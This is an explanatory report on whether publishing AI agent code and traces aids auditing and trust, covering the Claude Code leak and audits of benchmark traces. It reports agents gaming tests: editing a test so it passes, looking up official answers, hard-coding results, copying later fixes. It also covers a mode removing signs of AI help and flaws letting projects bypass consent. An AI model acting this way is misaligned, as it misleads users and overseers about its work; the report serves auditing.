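# Whether publishing AI agent code and traces improves auditability and user trust

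## What can a developer publish about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) combined with software that lets it act. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, write and run computer programs on the user's own machine. Other agents operate a web browser or update a company's customer records. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted in *How I think about Codex* (Willison, 2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, or agent code, is the software around the model, including its tools, standing instructions, permission rules, memory and the control loop in which it acts. Some researchers call it a scaffold. This software can keep a step-by-step record of each run, known as a trace, a log or a transcript.

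A developer can publish an AI agent's code, its traces, or both. Supporters of publishing expect outsiders to find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, and users to learn when to trust an agent. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the developer releases and to whom.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a user has a small invoicing program that fails an automatic test. An invoice dated 31 January 2026, with thirty days to pay, should be due on 2 March, but the program gives 1 March. The user opens a coding agent and types: "The due-date test fails. Find the cause and fix it."

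The user's request is a small part of the text that reaches the model. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how OpenAI's agent assembles the rest. The agent code supplies general instructions for the model and a list of the available tools. It then adds a message about which folders the model may change and which commands need the user's approval, followed by any standing instructions the user has saved, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. OpenAI's server puts all this in order and adds a system message, whose content only the server controls, to produce the finished prompt.

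The model's reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request, in a fixed format, for the agent code to do something. Here the first reply is a call to run the test. The agent code checks the call against its permission rules, runs the command, appends the result ("expected 2 March, got 1 March") to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The second call opens the source file, where the program adds 29 days instead of 30. The third changes the number, and the fourth runs the test again, which passes. The model then gives its final answer, a message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

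| Part of the run | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "The due-date test fails. Find the cause and fix it." | User |
| Rest of the prompt | General instructions, tool list, permission rules, current folder | Agent code, with additions from the user's settings and the model provider's server |
| Model output | Some reasoning, then a call to run the test | Model |
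| Execution of the call | The command runs on the user's machine | Agent code |
| Tool result | "Expected 2 March, got 1 March" | The user's program, passed on by the agent code |
| Final answer | "The code added 29 days instead of 30. I corrected it and the test passes." | Model |

In a second run, the third tool call could instead edit the test so that it expects 1 March. The test would pass, and a final message of "the test now passes" would be true, but the invoices would still be wrong. Someone who knows only the outcome could not distinguish this run from the first without the trace, which shows the difference at the third call.

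An agent's results depend on its code, or harness, as well as its model. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which the software vendor Composio ran one model through eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. Success rates ranged from 68% to 88%. That is a gap of only five tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a benchmark score reported with only the model's name clearly leaves out relevant information.

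### What there is to release, and to whom

Agent code is the most familiar thing to release because it is ordinary software. In April 2025, OpenAI published the code of Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, under the Apache 2 licence, which allows anyone to reuse and modify it. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, could copy the agent's main prompt from the code on the day of release. A developer can also publish this standing text for the model, loosely called the system prompt, while keeping the code closed. The Codex repository does not contain the whole prompt, however, because the system message comes from OpenAI's server.

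A developer can publish an agent's code, which describes what the agent can do in any run, and traces, which each cover one run. The developer has to choose which traces to publish. Traces of customers' work contain customers' files, so publishing them would expose those files. This is less of a problem with traces from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that several public leaderboards for coding agents (SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench) have begun to release benchmark traces.

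A developer can withhold an agent's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps the model writes out before it acts or answers, while publishing nearly everything else. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server sends Codex a readable summary of the reasoning along with a block of encrypted text. Codex sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it. Although anyone can inspect the code that handles the block, only OpenAI can read the encrypted text. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and from then on the user cannot read everything the model is working from. Developers have commercial and safety reasons for withholding reasoning.

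Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model produces. An outsider who has them could run the same model on other machines, repeat the invoice repair fifty times and vary the instructions. Otherwise, the outsider must use the provider's service and can repeat the experiment only while the provider keeps that version running. Developers can also release training data and documentation. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) records the availability of weights, data, code, scaffolding and documentation for each agent studied, but has no entry for traces.

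A developer can release each of these things to the public, to users or to an appointed auditor. The public can look without asking anyone. Users see what appears on the screen during their own run, and perhaps a saved copy. An appointed auditor is a person or organisation that gets access under agreed terms, possibly to material that neither the public nor users see. In the case of Codex, anybody can read the agent code, the user can also follow the commands and results of the run, and an auditor could read the reasoning if OpenAI agreed to decrypt it. These audiences also need different things. A researcher who wants to compare a thousand runs will get little help from the list of actions on one user's screen. Users can't tell from a public archive of benchmark traces whether the repair an agent made for them this morning was sound.

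### What a full trace contains

Kirgis and colleagues, a group from Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and several evaluation organisations, divide the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. They developed the scheme for benchmark tests, but most of it carries over to everyday use. (They call the agent code a scaffold and keep the word "harness" for the outer software that hosts a test and handles its grading.)

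The inputs are everything in place before the agent acts: the task and its constraints, any system prompt, and the configuration of the agent code, including its tools and stopping conditions. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to work out exactly what a model received because these inputs come from different parties. For the invoice repair, a complete set of inputs would include the server's system message, which the user never had.

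An agent executes a task in a loop, and a full record of that loop includes every model output with its reasoning, every tool call, every result and error message, and the changing state of the files or web pages the agent works on. Some agents take a few steps, while others take thousands or start more agents that work in parallel, which makes the record branch. Kirgis and colleagues consider the reasoning especially important because signs of intent and of safety problems often appear there before the agent acts.

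The outputs are the final submission and its grading. On a benchmark, code or another model grades the run, and the grade can be wrong. The code's matching rule may be too strict, or the model may grade the same answer differently on different tries. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want the log to also include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. The invoice repair has no grader except the test, so its outputs are the changed file and the closing message.

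How much of this an outsider needs depends on what they want to find out. The execution record is enough to show whether an agent can locate a bug, but an outsider also needs the full instructions to decide whether the agent cheated. Changing the expected date in the test is cheating if the task was to repair the program, but it is good work if the user had said that the test was out of date.

### Auditability and trust

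Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can check a claim about an agent against evidence. It depends on both the claim and the evidence, so an agent can be auditable in one respect but not in another. If a developer claims that its agent always asks before changing files outside the project folder, the agent's code is good evidence, provided the published code is what actually runs. Checking the claim that the agent repaired the invoice program without touching the test requires the trace of that run. Checking a claimed success rate of 80% on a benchmark requires the traces and grading of all the runs, or enough access to repeat them.

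Trust is harder to define because the word covers both reported trust and reliance. Reported trust is a user's answer to a question such as "How far do you trust this agent?" Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the repair and sending out the invoices, or checking first. Neither is good or bad in itself. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches the agent's reliability, so that users accept correct work and reject faulty work.

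Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 70 right. One user accepts all 100 results. This user's false trust, the share of accepted results that are wrong, is 30%. A warier user accepts 50 results picked at random, of which about 15 will be wrong. This user relies on the agent half as much and would probably report less trust in it, but false trust is still about 30%. A third user looks for signs of error and accepts 72 results, 66 of them right and 6 wrong, so false trust is about 8%. If traces help users, they should make people act more like the third user. A study that finds only that users report more trust after seeing a trace does not show whether the trace helped them.

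Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should release the traces behind benchmark results by default, with restricted access where necessary, because scores alone are weak evidence. Benchmarks mostly report pass or fail, and analysts who read the traces have found shortcuts, faulty graders and harmful actions behind the results. When developers announce a new model, they currently ask the public to take its benchmark results on trust. There is a similar argument for publishing agent code, since it contains permission rules and instructions that shape what the agent does. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that published traces will contaminate later tests, by letting answers leak into training data, and will expose trade secrets and private information. They propose anonymisation and restricted access in response. Reading traces at scale is also expensive, and the models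 that do most of the reading make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a few traces closely yields more than spending the same money on extra test runs. They say less about the risk that a long, orderly trace might persuade users that an answer is right without helping them to check it.

### What developers had published by the end of 2025

The best available count of open and closed agents is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty-three were fully closed at the product level. The other seven had an open harness or framework: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's MobileAgent, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Browser Use, WRITER and n8n. Even an open harness usually relied on a closed model, because most of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

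Ten of the 30 agents gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. They also report that 12 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. The 12 seems to come from a separate question about activity statistics, so it should not be added to the other two counts. For example, the survey's entry for Claude Code lists summarised reasoning and a visible to-do list under traces, while under usage monitoring it notes that users can see how much of the model's context they have used.

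All these trace figures describe what the user of a run can see. Reading them as counts of developers who publish traces for everyone would greatly overstate how open the field was.

Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to list 95 candidates for the survey, then chose 30 agents using their own criteria. An agent had to be able to carry out most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls in a row, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also needed substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on certain lists of leading AI companies. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skill. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, each taking the fields closest to their expertise, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to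 send corrections. Twenty-three per cent responded in some form, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no experiments, although they opened accounts and tried demos where they could. They read the open-source agents' documentation but not the code, so "open" in the survey does not mean that the released code was checked for completeness. The selection also favours big commercial products and leaves out agents that only write software, many of which have open code. Aider, which VibeTested's *Best terminal coding agent* (2026) lists as open source, was among the 95 candidates but missed the final list. Zaninotto found 246 open-source repositories containing harnesses for coding agents. Seven out of 30 is therefore a fair picture of the most prominent general-purpose products, but probably too low for agents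 as a whole.

An earlier edition, compiled by Casper and colleagues, listed released code for 33 of 67 systems at the end of 2024. That share is higher than the later figure of 23% partly because the earlier edition included 18 academic projects, 16 of which had released code. Among the 49 company systems, 17 had released code, or about 35%. The new selection criteria could easily explain the remaining difference, so comparing the two editions does not show that developers became more secretive.

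The 2025 counts have not changed since. Staufer and colleagues repeated them in the conference version they presented in Montreal in June 2026, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page still dates its snapshot 31 December 2025. Codex remains open. In *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) wrote in August that the open-source harness powers the Codex app, the terminal version and the extension for code editors. VibeTested's list, updated in November, includes both Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as open source. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally shipped a file that exposed the Claude Code agent code that runs on users' machines, 512,000 lines by the count in Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026). Copies spread within hours, so outsiders can study code that Anthropic never chose to publish.

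## What does an agent's source code reveal?

Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source on 31 March 2026 is a rough natural experiment on publishing agent code. Before the release, outsiders could use the agent, report bugs and analyze the compressed program on their own machines. Afterward they could also read the original source, while the company, the model and the customers stayed the same. What readers learned in the next few days therefore gives some idea of what publication adds. Some of it was less new than it seemed, because *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, points out that much of the agent's prompt text was already readable in the package.

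### How the code got out

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that sell closed software this way usually ship a compressed version that is hard to read. VentureBeat (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the original code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage containing the full source in nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, posted a link on X.

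Anthropic told reporters that a human error in packaging had caused the release and that no customer data or credentials had been exposed. Boris Cherny, an engineer on Claude Code, said in remarks quoted by PiunikaWeb (2026) that deployment included a few manual steps and that the team had got one wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, notes that the leak did not include the model's weights and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

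### What readers found

Much of the early coverage was about unreleased Anthropic features. Engineer's Codex counts 44 hidden feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The best known, KAIROS, controls an agent that keeps running in the background. Every few seconds the code prompts the model to check whether anything is worth doing, and the agent keeps a daily log that it cannot erase. Competitors could use this information, but customers learned little from it about the agent they already had. According to *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), the version that Anthropic shipped to customers did not contain KAIROS.

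Readers also worked out how Claude Code remembers a project from one session to the next. VentureBeat, relying partly on posts on X, and Engineer's Codex give the same account. The prompt always includes a short index, and each line points to a file of notes that the agent opens when needed. The agent searches the records of old sessions for particular words but never loads them whole. Under its instructions, the model should treat the notes as hints and check them against the project itself. If the agent keeps repeating an outdated claim about a project, an auditor would therefore know to check the index and the note files.

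The permission checks are partly ordinary code and partly a model's judgement. VentureBeat mentions more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands, the typed instructions an agent can use to change or delete files. An outsider can work out from such code how it will handle a given command. Engineer's Codex describes another check, in which the agent code sends the command to Claude in a separate prompt asking whether it is safe. The source shows that this check exists and how the prompt is worded, but not how often Claude answers correctly.

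Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the agent's source code for the names of other companies and found that some get special treatment. One list contains 489 tool names. When Claude Code uses a listed tool, the user sees a compact summary, while other tools fill the screen with raw output. Another list has 89 entries for websites, mostly technical documentation, that the agent may open without the user supplying the address. Ong and Vikati name the files and reproduce some of the code, so anyone with a copy can repeat the search. They conclude that none of this changes which tools Claude recommends. But they suggest that a company on the website list has an advantage when Claude compares products, because its documentation is easier to reach. The code doesn't show whether this affects the recommendation, because that depends on how the model uses the documentation.

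The findings that mattered most to users were about things Claude Code did without showing them. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that scans prompts for profanity and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the source, told the magazine that this does not change the model's answers and only measures whether users are getting more frustrated. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it more important how a company uses such a signal. The leaked source does not show this, because it covers only the program on the user's machine.

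Kim also pointed out an "undercover" mode, which removes Anthropic's internal names, and even the words "Claude Code", from contributions to public software projects. Scientific American presents this as a tool hiding its part in the work. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the mode more narrowly, as a way to keep internal information from leaking when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. Engineer's Codex agrees that the mode was for staff, but adds that their contributions then carried no sign that an AI had helped. Maintainers of those projects had more reason to care about this than ordinary customers did, though someone who read only the headline could easily have thought otherwise.

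VentureBeat reports that comments in the source gave a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for the fourth. Such figures could help users decide how much of a model's output to check, but only if they knew what Anthropic had counted as a false claim and on which tasks, so a published evaluation would be much more useful than a code comment.

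Other reports are unconfirmed, though they would matter to paying customers if true. *Claude Code Source Leak* claims that after three server errors in a row the program switched users from Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, to the cheaper Sonnet without telling them. It also describes a bug that made some conversations use 10 to 20 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and charge for use. *Dafuq* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that an Anthropic developer confirmed a bug in usage costs and promised a fix, but put the gain at less than 1%. It is unclear whether this was the same bug or whether anyone found it through the leak.

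### Takedowns and rewrites

Anthropic withdrew the package and sent takedown notices to the code-sharing site GitHub. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had stated that most copies of the leaked repository infringed its rights as much as the original did. Some developers lost repositories that contained nothing from the leak, only copies of material that Anthropic had made public. Cherny said that this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it.

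Other developers rewrote the program in different programming languages. Engineer's Codex reports that the creator of the most popular rewrite, claw-code, used OpenAI's Codex, and that no court had considered whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. The leak gave outsiders plenty to read, but they were poorly placed to audit the agent because they had only one version of the code, no permission to use it and no promise of another version.

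### Agents that are open by design

Developers of open agents keep publishing new versions, so outsiders can follow the changes. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. They compared the July 2026 releases of Codex and Gemini CLI with copies from April, but for Claude Code they had only the source code leaked in March. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, which Barbaste and colleagues warn may differ from the leaked code.

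Their comparison shows some of what an outsider can learn from source code. Codex and Gemini CLI both have built-in sandboxes for three operating systems. These sandboxes limit what a command can reach on the user's machine. In the leaked Claude Code, the sandbox was optional. Codex also combines written policy rules with a model that reviews approval requests. Between April and July, Codex copied the names of Claude Code's hooks, the points at which users can insert their own commands, and added a way to import Claude Code sessions. Across the agents, rules about behaviour moved from the prompt to configuration settings. That should make auditing easier wherever the agent code enforces the setting, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

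Source code is especially good evidence that a program lacks something. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven agents runs on a general-purpose agent framework, a ready-made library for building agents. No one could be sure of that just from using the agents. The same is true of claims that users care about more, such as a promise that an agent never uploads files from outside the project folder.

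A developer can also replace an open agent with a closed one. Barbaste and colleagues, drawing on company announcements, report that in May 2026 Google named a closed-source program, Antigravity CLI, as the successor to Gemini CLI. On 18 June it ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers, but business customers with the right licence kept access. Anyone can still read Gemini CLI's published code, but consumers who moved to Antigravity CLI now use an agent whose source they can't see.

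### Do more readers find more faults?

*Claude Code Source Leak*, published by Kilo, which has a rival coding agent, argues that open code gets security review throughout its development, whereas leaked code gets all its scrutiny at once. The programmer Eric Raymond made an early version of this claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), writing that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If that holds for agents, outsiders should find faults in Codex and Gemini CLI that they would miss in a closed product.

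The evidence from agents is thin. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined 3,864 bugs that users had reported on GitHub and developers had closed by 12 December 2025, more than three months before the leak. Of these, 2,343 were in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. The paper describes all three tools as open source, but Claude Code's core was closed. According to *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), the tool's public repository held only 279 files, which formed a shell for plugins. Users had therefore reported more than two thousand genuine bugs in Claude Code without being able to read its core source.

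These counts also depend on how many people use each agent and how its developers label and close reports, so they don't show that closed code gets better scrutiny. They do show how much users can find without the source. The most common symptoms were API errors, terminal problems and failed commands, all of which users notice as they work. Security bugs made up about 1.6% of the reports for Claude Code, 1.8% for Codex and 2.1% for Gemini CLI. The differences are small, and people often report security flaws privately, so these percentages are weak evidence about whether open code helps.

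Security researchers also found serious flaws in Claude Code while its source was closed. Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, reports that the security company Check Point disclosed some in February 2026, a month before the leak. These flaws let a malicious project bypass the user consent step. Engineer's Codex mentions a flaw in Codex, whose code is published, that let attackers steal GitHub access tokens with a specially written branch name, but does not say that anyone found it by reading the code.

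Research on ordinary software supports a modest version of Raymond's claim. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013) had 30 hired developers review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More reviewers will tend to find more vulnerabilities, but a single competent reviewer may miss some. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) found that Linux kernel files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. The study counted people who edited the code, rather than people who reviewed it, and heavily edited files may be riskier anyway. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a large number of contributors as a sign of careful review.

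Heartbleed shows how long a serious bug can survive in public code. It was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of web traffic, and it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012. Anyone could read it, but very few people were paid to, and the bug became public only in April 2014, after a Google researcher and the security company Codenomicon had found it independently.

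In the xz case, a contributor spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of a widely used compression tool, then put a backdoor into versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March. He started looking because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long, and public access to the code helped him trace the cause. Even a careful reader of the public repository would have been misled, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged release.

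These cases suggest that open code helps most in finding behaviour that has no visible symptoms. Users will report a failed command whether or not they can read the source. They are unlikely to notice that an agent logs their swearing, which is the kind of behaviour readers found within days of the Claude Code leak. But somebody has to read the code, and Codex alone had grown to about 1.1 million lines by July 2026. Language models may make this easier. Nolan reports that in March Anthropic described its Opus models as able to find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves, an ability that helps attackers as well as auditors.

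### Changing one part and running the agent again

*The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* (Moore, 2026) distinguishes auditing what an agent produced from understanding how the system works. Its example is Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, which keeps an auditable history of its outputs. A laboratory can check the calculations and citations in that history, but it can't find out why the system chose one tool over another or how an internal reviewer came to accept an analysis. The laboratory may also be unable to repeat the work six months later if Anthropic has changed the product. With open agent code and a model on its own computers, it could preserve the prompts, tools, permissions and software versions, then change one of them and see what happens. Moore adds that having a model's weights does not make the model interpretable, so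 the laboratory would still have to learn how the system works by experimenting with it.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a software package for testing how changes to an agent affect its behavior. It runs on Pi, an open-source harness with a short system prompt and few tools. A researcher describes a baseline agent and a set of conditions, each changing some part of the agent, such as its system prompt, tools or stored memories about the user. TRACE records everything the model receives and runs each condition repeatedly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It can also replace a tool with a stand-in that always returns the same result. If the search tool returns the same ten articles in every run, a change in the agent's citations can't come from differences in the search results.

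Hagar used TRACE to test whether one or two remembered sentences about a user change the sources an agent cites. The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, they could search a fixed set of ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from right-leaning publishers and one that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory. Hagar compared agents with no memory to agents with one of nine memories, including a placebo about a houseplant on the user's desk. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times under each of the ten conditions, for 3,000 runs in total. Every answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model and with the articles in the same order.

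| What the memory says about the user | Outcome | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher is among the first three sources cited | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a named centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Identifies as a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
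| Identifies as a Democrat | Same | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Same | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Answer cites the misinformation article | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The balance score is the number of right-leaning sources minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of sources counted. It runs from −1 to +1. A rise of 0.125 is like replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. The placebo had no detectable effect.

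The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With the distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. Another sentence in that memory described the user as developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distrusting the media from that of being interested in the theory. TRACE would make it easy to test the two sentences separately.

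Hagar could have learned from Pi's source that memories enter the prompt, but not how large these effects are. In a commercial product, a researcher usually can't see or control the whole memory system. TRACE allows that control but is less realistic. It does not reproduce Claude Code or Codex, and Hagar cautions that the results may not carry over to them. Codex's open licence at least allows researchers to make similar changes in the product's own code. Answering Ong and Vikati's question about the website list requires the same method. Researchers would give the agent one task many times, with a company's documentation on the list and then without it, and count the recommendations.

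### What the source leaves open

An agent's source code sets out the actions the agent may take, but the model's output determines which ones it takes. The code is the same whether the agent repairs the invoice bug or edits the test so that it passes, so an auditor who had read every line would still need the trace to see which it did.

Some of the instructions and settings are also on the provider's server. OpenAI adds a system message to Codex's prompt there, and Moore notes that commercial providers can change the model, its instructions or its safeguards without the customer having any control over it. The same model name may also refer to different models over time. TRACE therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports using, and can run the conditions in random order so that a change partway through does not affect only one of them.

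Finally, the program that runs may differ from the source that people read. The leaked source included KAIROS, which customers' copies lacked, and the xz release contained a script that was missing from the public repository. Codex users can avoid this problem on their own machines by building the program from the published code. When software runs on someone else's server, users have to trust the operator unless it provides attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program ran.

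## What have outsiders found in published traces?

Outsiders have mostly read traces from benchmarks, since developers and testers release few others. Some readers found agents that cheated, and others found tasks with wrong answers. They also found faults that maintainers had missed in the software that runs and scores the tests.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards in a few days from released files, without running an agent or calling a model. Liu found three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where a Princeton-led group compares many models using the same test software, and one in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from Sierra. HAL encrypts its trace archives but publishes the script that decrypts them.

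### An agent that was graded half the time

TAU-bench Airline, one of the benchmarks on HAL, has 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations for a customer played by another language model. HAL ran nine models on it with two harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while Generalist is HAL's own general-purpose harness. Liu compared them on the 41 tasks whose correct solution reads or changes the airline's database. In HAL's published results, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader would naturally conclude that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

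The traces suggested a grading problem instead. TAU-bench grades an episode, meaning one attempt at one task, only when the conversation formally ends. That happens if the agent calls a tool such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually did its work, sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer rarely answered with the stop signal, and without it the grader didn't run and HAL stored the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

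Out of 100 Generalist episodes, the grader ran on about 51 and passed 30. The other 49 counted as failures, which gives the published accuracy of 0.30. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions on a copy of the airline's database, applied the benchmark's own rule, and found that about 13 of the 49 should have passed. That raises the accuracy to 0.43, level with Tool-Calling. Knowing that only 51% of episodes were graded would have warned readers, but they would still have needed the traces to correct the score. Dividing 30 by 51 gives 59%, which is much too high because the ungraded episodes passed less often.

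Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. Liu counts these passes because Tool-Calling had already benefited from the benchmark in the same way. The tasks that require a change are firmer evidence. On those, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in each of the 23 newly passed episodes the agent had made the required change.

Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models after the correction, mostly by a few points. The data show that the large gap came from the grader, but each comparison includes only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, too few to show that the two harnesses are equally good. HAL also found that specialised harnesses did better on two other benchmarks, and Liu's correction doesn't affect those results.

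### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL also publishes what each run cost. Its logging software recorded many model calls twice, once in an outer layer of the program and once in the inner layer that contacted the provider, and HAL included both entries in the cost. For Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, the leaderboard lists $149.98. Liu counted each call once and got $74.99, or about $1.50 for each of the 50 tasks instead of $3.00. Nobody could tell from the price alone which figure was right.

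HAL counted some model calls twice, depending on the harness and the model provider. The recorded usage was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. HAL plots accuracy against cost to help people choose a model. The error moved only some points on those charts, which distorted comparisons that a uniform doubling would have preserved. HAL's team had removed the duplicate calls when preparing traces for its own log analysis, but not when calculating costs.

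For anyone who reads traces, the most important error is in the list of actions. To work out what the database should look like at the end of a task, the grader runs the reference solution in the same software environment the agent used. That environment adds every action to a single list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete correct solution. Someone who used these lists to study or train a model would partly be using the grader's actions. Liu could separate the agent's actions from the grader's only because the archives also contained the model's raw output.

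The τ²-bench error concerns old traces and new graders. When maintainers improve a grader, they can apply it to stored traces so that old and new scores remain comparable. Liu did this with four versions of the software and got three kinds of result:

- The maintainers had announced a change to the banking grader and warned that scores before and after it were not comparable. It moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
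- A release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and the release notes listed the changes without that warning. The new criteria reversed 77 of 800 results, some in each direction.
- On the telecom tasks, the re-grading program misidentified how the agents in four files had been set up and rebuilt the test without some of the tools their actions needed. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the program printed them like any other result.

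Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive, and HAL added notes to the leaderboard. The notes warn readers about the costs and the recorded actions, and describe Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound. People who had already downloaded the traces or copied a score into a paper would not see them. By 3 November HAL had not recalculated the costs or removed the grader's actions from its archives. Sierra's maintainers had not replied to Liu's reports about their benchmarks, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

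Liu's audit also needed a correction. Its first version counted an episode as graded only if the reference solution came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes where the solution came in the middle. Liu posted the correction in November, along with the scripts that reproduce the new figures.

### What agents did to pass, and why they failed

HAL's own team had found other problems in the same archive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The runs cost about $40,000. The team analysed some of the traces with Docent, a program in which language models look for behaviour described in a written rubric. The main analysis covered 1,634 traces from three benchmarks, or 7.5% of the total. The team then checked a sample of the flagged traces by hand, which shows how often the flags were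 right but not how much Docent missed.

In eight cases, agents working on a web-research benchmark found the official answers online instead of doing the research. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Airline agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a benchmark scores as zero, the same as a refusal, although it is worse for the customer. The environment also contributed to some failures. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

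The analysis also showed that one of the TAU-bench agents had examples in its prompt taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for that agent's runs and had to leave them out of the results. The agent's code was public in the benchmark's official repository, but the leak had gone unnoticed, apparently because nobody had compared the examples with the test tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public traces and compared their findings with reports from several evaluation organisations. They then sorted the problems by the conclusion a reader would want to draw from a benchmark score.

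| Conclusion from a score | What can go wrong | Example found in traces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the ability | The score is too high | Coding agents copy a fix from the project's later history |
| The agent has the ability | The score is too low | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16% |
| The ability will be useful in practice | The test leaves out something users need | Maintainers would reject many software fixes that pass the tests |
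| The agent is safe to use | The score hides a harmful action | Agents charge or refund customers more than twice the correct amount |

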